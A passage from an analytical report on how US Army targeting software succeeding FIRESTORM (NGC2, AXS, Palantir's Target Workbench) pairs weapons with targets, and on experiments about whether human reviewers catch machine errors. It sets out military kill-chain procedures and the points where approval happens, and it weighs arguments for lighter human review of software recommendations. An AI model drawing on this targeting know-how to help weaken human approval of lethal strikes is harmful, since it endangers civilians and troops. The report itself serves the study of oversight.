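At an Army conference with industry in Nashville in December 2022, Colonel Rory Crooks, who ran the Army's modernisation team for long-range artillery and missiles, listed the programs meant to speed up targeting. *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* (Graham, 2023) reports that, at levels above the brigade, new versions of AFATDS would help pair weapons with distant targets. FIRESTORM would work at brigade level and below, pairing sensors in the close fight with the best direct and indirect weapons.

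That article seems to be the last public mention of FIRESTORM. It describes what FIRESTORM "will" do, so the Army still had plans for it at the start of 2023, more than two years after Yuma. The Army may since have cancelled it, renamed it or absorbed it into another program. As late as 2021, FIRESTORM was still a laboratory project without a formal acquisition program, and such a project can disappear without an announcement.

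The Armaments Center at Picatinny, which developed FIRESTORM, went on to develop the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), the successor to the Army's AFATDS artillery software. *Armaments Center’s zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches* (Arnold, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the center develops AXS but does not mention FIRESTORM. Some of the same engineers may have worked on both, and ideas may have carried over, but there is no public evidence that AXS or any other later system uses FIRESTORM's code.

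### What does the job now

Several programs now share the work that officials credited to FIRESTORM in 2020. They are part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's effort to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with applications that use the same data. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado has tested the full system, from radios to applications, with a team of companies led by Anduril. The 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii has tested a software-only version with a team led by Lockheed Martin.

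AXS sends missions to the guns. The U.S. Army reports that AXS first passed a mission to a rocket launcher in May 2025, in a rehearsal at Fort Bragg without a live rocket. By then, Army leaders had redirected the AXS developers from coordination work, such as creating targets, to "tactical and technical" fire missions. In artillery, tactical fire direction includes choosing which unit fires and how many rounds, and technical fire direction means calculating the gun's settings. A separate program, the Joint Targeting Integrated Command and Control Suite, is to handle coordination and deconfliction for divisions and corps.

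Palantir's Target Workbench comes closest to FIRESTORM's central function. At the first test in Colorado it "managed, tracked and allocated resources for each target", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*, which reads like a company announcement. "Allocated" is as ambiguous as "tasked" was in 2020. The program may have chosen a weapon for each target, or it may have recorded an officer's choice.

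Spreading the work over several programs makes it harder to tell where a pairing is decided. One application may influence whether an aircraft or a howitzer attacks, and a second may influence which howitzer. A third may help determine whether the airspace is clear, which can rule out the first application's choice. An officer may be in charge of each step and still not see how the steps together produced the final pairing.

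### Who approves at each step

The most detailed public description of the people involved comes from Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike*, a report from Ivy Sting 1 in September 2025. Ivy Sting was a series of five exercises in which the 4th Infantry Division built up its use of NGC2. The report sets out the division's existing procedure, which the new software was supposed to speed up:

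1. A target arrives from the Army's intelligence database at the strike cell, a group of intelligence and artillery staff who vet it largely by hand.
2. The Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell, which manages the airspace for the division commander, selects the means of attack.
3. If that is artillery, the Fire Control Element picks the unit that is in the best position and has the most rounds.
4. The fire direction cell passes the mission to the howitzer.

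Two groups thus make the two pairing decisions in turn. The Fire Control Element can choose the best battery but cannot reconsider whether a helicopter would have been better. FIRESTORM was supposed to compare all the available weapons at once. This can produce better assignments, but it also combines both decisions into a single recommendation.

Sergeant First Class Nicholas Kindel, who worked in the division's fire support section, described a shorter route from observer to guns at Ivy Mass, the division-sized exercise that followed in May 2026 (quoted in Bailey and Walker, 2026, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*). He said every forward observer had a hand-held device, and algorithms sorted its data and published it to the division artillery's map and to AXS. The fire support officer, "using all relevant targeting information", then sent the mission to the guns and could follow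 it to the end.

| Step | Person or staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying the target | Forward observer, or a soldier who checks what the software has flagged | Recognition models search drone video |
| Accepting it as a target | Strike cell | Shared data and map |
| Choosing the kind of weapon | Joint Air-Ground Integration Cell | Target Workbench, to an unclear extent |
| Choosing the artillery unit | Fire Control Element | AFATDS or AXS |
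| Sending the mission | Fire support officer, in Kindel's account | AXS |
| Firing | Gun crew | AXS delivers the mission |

The table combines the existing procedure from 2025 with Kindel's account from 2026, and the division may not have used all of these steps together. Kindel may have left out the two cells that choose the weapon. If the division instead dropped those cells for some missions, one officer would have taken over both pairing decisions, and it would matter a great deal whether AXS showed that officer several options or only one.

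In the 25th Infantry Division's procedure, too, an officer at the fire direction centre works out "if, when, and how" to attack after observers send in target data, according to Soldier Systems Daily. The division connected AXS to a prototype data platform that uses artificial intelligence to speed up this process.

### "Generates the fire mission"

In November 2025, Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, described a more automatic start to the process. At Ivy Sting 2, a drone sent video to recognition software that the division had trained to identify old vehicles on the range as tanks. "So now it identifies that as a tank, which generates the fire mission", Ellis told reporters. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* quoted the remark, and the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) contains the full transcript.

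The sentence most likely means that the software created a draft of a fire mission, which is an order to a weapon crew, and that the draft waited for a person. On its own, the sentence could also mean that a label from the software sent an order straight to the guns, but Ellis's later answers make that very unlikely. When Greg Jaffe of The New York Times asked whether humans still always had eyes on the target before the decision to fire, Ellis answered "Yep" and added that the division was "still early on".

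Even so, the software could now start the process in place of an observer, and a person would then let it continue or stop it. Ellis still had an observer on the ground who could start the process as before.

Ellis also described two ways a detection could reach a person. Some cases "get kicked out for a human to decide on". In others the machine is "very highly confident" that it has found a tank, and "then the human looks at that" and the targeting work goes ahead. He may not have meant a sharp distinction. But if confident detections did get a lighter check, the errors most likely to go unnoticed would be those the software made with high confidence.

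The exercise hardly tested the choice of weapon. The division had three howitzers about 100 metres apart, so for most targets one was as good as another. At Ivy Sting 1 it had fired only one gun, and Breaking Defense noted the lack of a choice of weapons. Managing airspace was also simple, because the division controlled the range and the airspace above it. Officials planned to address airspace deconfliction at Ivy Sting 3.

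### Times and error rates

Official and company accounts of the newer systems contain several times, most of which measure something other than the interval from detection to approval.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | Breaking Defense, Ivy Sting 1 | Fixing a fault in AFATDS on a rehearsal day |
| Under 30 seconds | Defence Industry Europe, Ivy Sting 1 | AXS crews becoming "digitally ready" |
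| About 10 minutes or less | Lieutenant Colonel Dana Lafarier, Ivy Sting 2 | Getting three guns into position and ready |
| More than 45 minutes, to under 5 | U.S. Army, Capstone 6 | Airspace deconfliction |
| "Faster", with no figure | Ellis, Ivy Sting 2 | Effect of the recognition software |

The 30 seconds is a set-up time, so it is not directly comparable with FIRESTORM's 20 or 32 seconds. It measures how soon a crew could receive a mission, not how soon anyone found a target or approved an attack. The two-hour delay came from an error in how AFATDS counts days. It happened once, so it does not show the typical difference between the systems, although Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025) reports Ellis as saying that soldiers had come to regard troubleshooting as a normal part of using AFATDS.

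Faster set-up can matter more to a crew than faster pairing. Breaking Defense reports that forces in Ukraine have to move within seven to eight minutes or come under fire. A battery that can receive missions as soon as it stops has more of that time to shoot, without anyone having to spend less time looking at the target.

Ivy Mass had the more relevant goal of reducing the average time from "sensor to decision". This measure would end when a person decides, so it would include the review but exclude the time taken by the gun crew and the shell's flight, which makes many of the 2020 figures hard to interpret. Bailey and Walker report neither the time achieved nor the share of decisions that turned out to be right.

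Error rates are missing. Ellis said in November 2025 that the division had so far tried the recognition software against one target, whose position it roughly knew, after training the software for a week on the old vehicles in the impact area. The trial shows that the connection from drone to software to artillery works, but it is a very weak test of recognition because the software had to find the same kind of wreck it had trained on, on the same range.

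A mixed area would be much harder, even for good software. Suppose a program flags 95 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles (these percentages are invented, since the Army has published none). In an area with 10 tanks and 500 other vehicles, it will flag on average 9.5 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so more than half of the vehicles it flags will not be tanks. On a range with one old tank and no other vehicles, the same program would never raise a false alarm. An error rate therefore means little without a description of what else was in the area.

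Joseph Welch, the Army's executive lead for NGC2, argued that even false detections can save time. Soldiers "can quickly reject them", he said, and the software has already narrowed down where they need to look. This helps a tired soldier watching many video feeds, but only if the software misses very little, because people will spend less time on the parts of the picture where it has flagged nothing.

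Welch also said that the actions soldiers take on recommendations are "in itself a form of reinforcement training" for the models. A soldier who rejects a recommendation that mistakes another object for a tank can help improve the software. But if the soldier approves it without looking carefully, the system may learn that the identification was correct, and the log will show agreement between human and machine. Someone would have to establish afterwards what the object was to keep such errors out of the training data, and the same check is needed to calculate an error rate.

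### Capstone 6 and the wider rollout

The 4th Infantry Division took NGC2 to Fort Irwin in July 2026 for Project Convergence Capstone 6. It had fired live with AXS again at Ivy Sting 4 in February (Walker, 2026, *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*), and at Ivy Mass it had worked under cyber and electronic attack from an Army team playing the enemy. Capstone 6 was larger, with about 10,000 participants and 90 technologies over ten days against a dedicated opposing force (Terrill, 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*).

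Computer simulations added more units on both sides. Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, explains that the simulations produced messages like those real units would send, and that staff could increase the traffic as needed. This could create a large number of targets competing for the same weapons, which Yuma had lacked. Simulation is less useful for testing identification, because a simulated tank arrives as a message, with no real object to look at.

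More than 100 assessors collected data, which analysts used to advise on how ready each technology was for acquisition. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, a staff officer, said the event let the Army evaluate how quickly data moves and how that helps commanders coordinate attacks (Lee, 2026, *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*). The Army does not appear to have published a time from detection to decision, an error rate for target recognition or a count of rejected recommendations. Its best-defined figure is for airspace. Clearance was the slowest part of the older process, so the airspace tool may save more time than any improvement in pairing.

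Two days after the exercise ended, the Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" in a statement (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" and expected to spend another year refining how the division fights with it. According to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), some parts might not go forward. Officials also said some hardware had trouble in the desert heat (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026).

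Few units have the NGC2 software that would affect target-to-weapon pairing. III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving NGC2's communications and computing equipment in September 2026, but the data and application layers are to come later. I Corps in Washington State was to get the full set, starting with software in October. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Army Modernization* (2026) that the Army lacked detailed schedule and cost information, which increases the risk that some units will not have the equipment by fiscal year 2032.

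The applications are still changing. In October 2026 the Army awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million over one year to build more of them (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). They will run on a common data layer that the Army established in June, with Anduril in the lead and Palantir as its partner (U.S. Army, 2026, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*). Welch has said that the Army intends to keep adding and replacing software as better products appear. The program that recommends a weapon could therefore change from year to year while the officer who approves its recommendations keeps the same job. A log of approvals would be hard to interpret unless it also recorded which program and version made each recommendation.

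## Experiments on how people review machine recommendations

FIRESTORM has no published error or rejection rates, so the best available guide to how its operators probably behaved is research on other people who did similar work, including officer cadets, serving soldiers and Air Force crews. None of these studies involved FIRESTORM, and their results are mixed.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

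Reviewers can accept a bad recommendation because they trust the machine too much, which psychologists call **automation bias**. They can also reject a good recommendation because they distrust the machine, which is usually called **algorithm aversion**. Whether human review improves the result depends on how often reviewers accept bad recommendations, how often they reject good ones, and how often the machine is right.

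Suppose that a share a of the recommendations is right, and that the reviewer rejects a share c of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. If there are only two options, so that rejecting one means taking the other, review reduces the number of errors only when

(1 − a) × c > a × f

The left side is the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors the reviewer adds. The table assumes a fairly careful reviewer who wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good recommendations.

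| Machine is right | Share of bad recommendations the reviewer must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 92.3% | 60% |
| 97% | Impossible, even if the reviewer catches all of them |

This counts every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true in war. If accepting a wrong recommendation does K times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, K multiplies the left side. For identification, K is large because a wrong acceptance may kill friendly soldiers, so even a reviewer who rejects too often is worth having. For pairing, K is often much smaller because the second-best weapon may still destroy the target. The case for having a person check every pairing is therefore weaker than for every target, provided the software pairs well.

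### Cadets identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. About half of the recommendations, chosen at random, were wrong. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier survey in nine countries.

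In the easier trials with algorithmic advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent, but those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice better measures how often people accept a bad recommendation. After adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, those estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

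Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. Timing could also explain it, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Another possible explanation is that the public scored only 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, against 77 per cent for the cadets, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The cadets did take sensible account of what they were told about the adviser, switching in 8.5 per cent of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way.

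The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about the same as the public. That figure is doubtful because the analysis appears to include trials in which the machine and the cadet agreed. Kahn and colleagues describe it as covering trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier trials each, and 44 per cent of those trials had algorithmic advice. That gives about 519 trials with algorithmic advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer, and the analysis has 516. Because "following" the advice meant switching to it, a cadet who was right the first time and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

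An operator approving a FIRESTORM pairing would probably do worse than the cadets' 8.3 per cent. The cadets chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas in C4ISRNET's account of Yuma the recommendation came first and the operator approved it in a few clicks. The easier trials also gave the cadets enough visual information to check the answer themselves. The cadets also had reason to stay alert because the machine was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

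*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published in 2024, had earlier reported worse results from two simulations of drone strikes. Participants identified targets and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. They were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than one of an enemy, so bad advice to hold fire caused more errors than bad advice to shoot. The cadets' lower error rate suggests that this degree of trust is not inevitable, at least among people with military training who can check the answer by eye.

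### When the person can see the target

The gunners at Yuma could also check by eye, through their sights. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment that put 81 trainee officers in a similar position, acting as the gunner at a remote weapon station. Each watched 12 short clips in which a person carried a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. AI labels on the screen were correct, incorrect or absent. For the last 27 participants, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips to make the labels more useful.

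The labels, whether right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions in either version. One of the harmless objects was an oddly shaped camera. When a person in military clothing appeared with a wrong label, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent if the person held a rifle and 32 per cent if the person held the camera, so the trainees would have shot the person with the camera about two times in three. The correct label did not significantly improve this result. Most trainees felt confident in their decisions even when they were wrong.

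The blurred version had only 27 participants, who made about 162 decisions in each set of clips, or roughly 54 for each kind of label, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result is still reasonable evidence that a gunner trusts the picture, but it is a much weaker guide to what an artillery operator does with only a map symbol.

### Serving soldiers who distrusted the machine

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made strike decisions using a replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" (the opposite of automation bias), especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

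Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa and one of the three researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky adds that this is one study "with clear limitations", and that nobody yet knows whether people rubber-stamp machine recommendations in practice, as is commonly assumed.

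This is the best evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to software, but it bears less directly on whether they catch its mistakes. A lower approval rate for the machine could mean that people examined its advice more closely, or that they disliked machines and rejected good and bad advice alike. The effect was also strongest where civilians might die, and a FIRESTORM pairing often carries no warning of civilian deaths. An operator who has already accepted that a launcher is hostile and is only choosing between a howitzer and a rocket has much less reason to hesitate.

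Reports from the war in Gaza suggested less caution than the experiment did. The paper, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, mentions reports that operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If they are right, the important human decision came earlier, when someone chose how certain the software had to be.

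Experiments also cannot easily reproduce the consequences that a real decision has for the person who makes it. The Modern War Institute article *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that a commander who trusts personal judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say that it was the most advanced tool available. This argument, though not a measurement, gives a reason to expect more deference to AI in a real headquarters than in a survey.

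### What a few seconds do to a review

FIRESTORM's fastest claimed times would have left people less than 20 seconds for all their tasks, and perhaps only a few seconds for approval. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested viewing times in that range. They showed 129 US residents pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The participants answered, saw a facial recognition system's decision, and answered again. The system was right in 92.3 per cent of cases, as the researchers had told them.

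The system's help improved people's accuracy at all three viewing times, most of all under higher time pressure. But on average they still did worse than the system would have done alone. By the break-even rule, a system that accurate would have required them to catch its bad decisions at 12 times the rate at which they rejected its good ones, and they did not. When the system was wrong, its advice lowered their accuracy at every viewing time, including 10 seconds, so a few more seconds did not stop bad advice from misleading them.

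The faces disappeared before participants gave either answer, so they could not look again after seeing the system's decision. Their position resembled that of an operator who has no time to open the drone video, and was harder than that of an operator who does. The system made only two errors in each block of 26 pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence of how any one person would respond to a longer series of mistakes. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant. People probably rely on a machine most when the task is hard for them, and judging within seconds which of several weapons is best is hard for almost anyone.

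*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists working with AI and found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the consequences worse when it occurred. The paper notes that its way of simulating time pressure may have affected this result. The pathologists were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct. An experienced artillery officer making a familiar choice between two guns might likewise resist a recommendation that contradicted their own judgment. But if the recommendation arrives with the target, the officer has little chance to form a judgment first.

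### Choosing the better of two vehicles

Few experiments resemble pairing, which involves choosing which of several means suits a task. The closest is in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), who worked with Australia's defence science agency. In their first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions. For each mission, they chose one of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect it. Rain and other conditions along the route changed the scores. A program called the Recommender proposed a vehicle and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its errors came from leaving out a relevant condition or miscalculating its effect.

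The researchers varied how much of the program's reasoning the students saw. The fuller display showed which conditions the program had considered and how it had scored each vehicle, so a student could notice that it had left out the rain. In this study, the fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. Letting students ask for the extra detail did not improve accuracy either, and they asked for it on only 41 per cent of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

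When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their studies with this task, they found that fuller displays improved both accuracy and speed, so the single result should not be given too much weight. They also note that in some earlier work, more explanation made people more likely to agree with the machine, including when it was wrong. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that recommendations made vehicle choices faster and more accurate, but that people seemed to examine the other information more closely when there was no recommendation. A design based on this finding would show the operator the target and the available weapons first and the software's choice a moment later, though the delay would use up some of the seconds that FIRESTORM was meant to save.

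*Transparent systems, opaque results*, also from 2025, reports experiments in which a program called Caskade recommended that people manoeuvre left or right. In the second experiment, people followed 75.3 per cent of the correct recommendations and 56.6 per cent of the wrong ones. Showing the program's reasoning made no significant difference on the eight trials when the program was wrong. By the break-even rule, these reviewers, who rejected 43.4 per cent of wrong recommendations and 24.7 per cent of correct ones, would reduce errors only if the program were right less than about 64 per cent of the time.

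Both tasks are easier to supervise than a FIRESTORM pairing. The students had two vehicles and one mission, with everything relevant on one screen, and they learned after each mission whether they had been right. An operator who approves one pairing at a time doesn't see all the relevant information together, and a hit or a miss doesn't show whether the choice of weapon was right. However, soldiers would know their weapons far better than students know imaginary drones, which should help them spot physically unsuitable recommendations.

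### Air Force crews and machine-made weapon matches

The US Air Force has tested software that does almost exactly the same job as FIRESTORM. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are two-week experiments in Las Vegas in which software developers work beside battle management crews. The second, in summer 2025, dealt with what the service calls "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Six companies and one military team built tools, and the organisers compared crews working with and without them.

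In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the project, said the software took about 8 seconds to produce ten options, while the human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. But the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Claude gave the example of software that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. The Recommender made the same sort of mistake when it overlooked rain, and a person who knows the weapon and the weather can catch such mistakes.

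Henley reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software was about as accurate as humans after two weeks of development. In one case, correcting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, told DefenseScoop that the software's error rates were "commensurate with human error" and that it could rank its recommendations by the commander's intent.

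The ranking matters because two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent 10 seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours. If 70 per cent of the solutions were valid, 1,800 would be bad. Nobody can review a list that long, so people look at the top, and the quality of their decisions depends on how many bad options the software ranks there, a figure the Air Force has not published.

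In the third sprint, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned whole courses of action, in which the choice of weapon is only one part. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable. People typically took 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable. Comparing the best software with typical human performance favours the software, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand to represent its effects. The 97 per cent figure therefore may not show whether the software had stopped making errors like the one about cloud.

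If software does reach 97 per cent accuracy on real pairings, routine human overrides could easily do more harm than good. A reviewer who rejected more than about 3 per cent of the good pairings would add more errors than they could remove, which would make the results worse overall unless accepting a bad pairing did much more harm than rejecting a good one.

The crews' trust grew as they used the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical at first but came to see some outputs as "80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Treating a recommendation as a draft to improve is a healthy way to use it, but it takes time. A later experiment, in May 2026, combined weapon matching with other tools. A captain quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) said that a team had previously needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete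 five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes per tasking, far more than the 20-second goal at Yuma allowed.

The participants were also unusually alert, because in May 2026 their job was to find faults in the software's logic while its developers sat behind them. Operators on an ordinary night shift would have less reason to look for faults. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on operators' performance and workload in 2025, and its scientists also analysed the next sprint. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes that sprint as freeing up operators' attention. None of Henley's accounts gives how many good and bad recommendations operators accepted, the result that would apply most directly to FIRESTORM.

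### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air defence system twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The soldiers electronically queried the aircraft's identification equipment and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

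The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, published in 2004, identified problems beyond the soldiers' trust in a screen. It found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, which left the crew with a limited view of the airspace. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic, that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that operators needed more involvement and control.

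The crew had a minute, three times as long as FIRESTORM's entire claimed process, but it did not help because, like an operator with only a label on a map, they had almost nothing to check the symbol against. Artillery operators face a different pressure, since they are usually not deciding whether to shoot at something that seems about to kill them, and they can wait longer if their orders allow it. The Board's finding about training also fits a point Kahn and colleagues make about procedures. If an army instructs its people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than the operator's psychology, and an experiment on individuals will not detect them.

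Overriding the machine is sometimes the riskier choice. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

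## What officials and rules said about the human role, and whether authority moved

On 22 April 2021, General Murray asked how long the Army could keep a person in every decision to shoot, citing the Patriot battery, which soldiers can set to fire automatically. He was speaking at an online conference that his command had organised with West Point's Lieber Institute, as the Association of the United States Army reported in *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority*. Such statements are the main public evidence of how officials saw the human role after Yuma, although what operators do can differ from the procedure officials describe.

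### Murray's hundred drones

Murray described a swarm of 100 drones, some armed and others scouting or jamming. According to Asia Times, he said a commander would not have 30 seconds to stand around a map and discuss them once they were three kilometres away. He doubted that a person could work out which drones to engage first and then make 100 separate decisions. He also asked whether a human needed to be in the loop when the target was a machine.

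The arithmetic supports his point. In 30 seconds, one person would have 0.3 seconds per drone, and ten people dividing the work would have 3 seconds. Drones would need to fly at 360 km/h to arrive that fast. At 100 km/h they would take 108 seconds, which would still give one person about a second per drone.

An officer could still approve the attack with a single decision about the whole swarm, but the authority to choose which weapon fires at which drone would then pass to the software. Murray said the issue was more nuanced than whether a human is in, on or off the loop.

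He said a human must be involved in deciding on any attack that could kill people. According to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*, he said the Army had worked that way at Yuma, where a person approved each computer-generated order before it went to the guns. His account is consistent with Coffman's 2020 rule that a human must confirm a target as hostile, and it is the clearest official support for the view that when FIRESTORM "tasked" artillery, it was delivering an order that someone had already approved.

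Murray's distinction between people and machines as targets is harder to apply on the ground than in the air. A shell aimed at an uncrewed launcher can kill soldiers standing beside it, and a vehicle that looks like a robot may have a crew. Before applying an exception for machines, a person or a program would have to establish that nobody was in or near the target.

Murray also argued that software could make identification safer. He said tank gunners used to qualify by naming 80 per cent of the vehicles on a set of flash cards, while algorithms in the Army's experiments could reach about 98.8 per cent. Neither news account describes the algorithms' test, so the two figures may not be comparable. Human review can be worthwhile even at 98.8 per cent accuracy. Under the break-even rule used earlier, if firing at the wrong object does ten times as much harm as letting a real target go, a reviewer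 who catches half of the software's errors reduces total harm as long as they reject fewer than about 6 per cent of correct identifications.

Murray was also concerned about legal advice. When he commanded troops in Afghanistan, a military lawyer stood at the map with the other staff and "always got a say". He expected such discussions to become rare, and neither he nor the speakers who followed him seemed to have a solution, Breaking Defense reported. Lawyers could review the software's settings and the permitted kinds of target before the fighting starts, much as artillery officers were already putting their judgement into the settings of AFATDS. Somebody would still have to check who was near a particular launcher before it was struck, because a lawyer approving settings in advance couldn't know that.

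### Building the loop first

Six months later, Murray and Hagner wrote that it "is Army policy" for a person always to make the decision. Their endnote cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* rather than an Army regulation. They called the debate about humans in and on the loop important, but wrote that "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop".

That order of work was reasonable for engineers who did not yet know whether a satellite could pass a target to a howitzer. It also carried a risk, because the way a team builds such a system can determine much of the human role before anyone debates it. For example, a screen that shows one recommended weapon and an approval button limits what the operator can judge.

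The same article reports that the Army's aim changed during the Yuma exercise from connecting "any sensor, any shooter" to connecting "all sensors, the best shooter". Finding the best shooter requires comparing shooters as well as networking them, so the new aim made pairing an explicit goal of the programme. Murray and Hagner wanted pairing done "at the speed of relevance".

In 2022, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Colonel Magsig said there "still has to be a human on the loop". In his next sentence he said that Defense Department policy required a human decision-maker for lethal weapons. A decision-maker has to act before anything fires, which is more than the supervision required of a human on the loop. Magsig evidently didn't intend the distinction, so his choice of "on" is poor evidence that the Army had relaxed its procedure.

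The military divides an attack into finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, targeting it, engaging it and assessing the result. Magsig wanted machines to help with the first four steps to speed up the cycle. The fourth step, targeting, normally includes choosing the means of attack, so he wanted machines to help with pairing as well.

### Official statements in 2025 and 2026

By November 2025 the Army was testing NGC2, and Major General Ellis told reporters that people still saw the target before the decision to fire. He said that as the number of video feeds grew, the software would help "prioritize and triage" them, according to the U.S. Army transcript. Triage affects which feeds a person looks at first, and when there are many, some may go unseen. Joseph Welch, the Army's lead for NGC2, said at the same briefing that the Army wanted to put more AI into cycles that people still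 ran by hand, because the manual work took time. Neither proposed removing the person who approves an attack.

A June 2026 report concerned targeting doctrine for the whole US military. Bloomberg had studied internal documents on a revision of the Pentagon's doctrine, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), from a Russian news site with government funding. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, says that humans initiate actions under the current rules, and that the new doctrine includes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control.

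These accounts are second-hand and come from outlets with a motive to make the Pentagon look reckless, so the exact wording is uncertain. If they are accurate, the doctrine describes a future practice that the 4th Infantry Division had already tried on a small scale at Ivy Sting 2, where software recognised a tank and generated the fire mission.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

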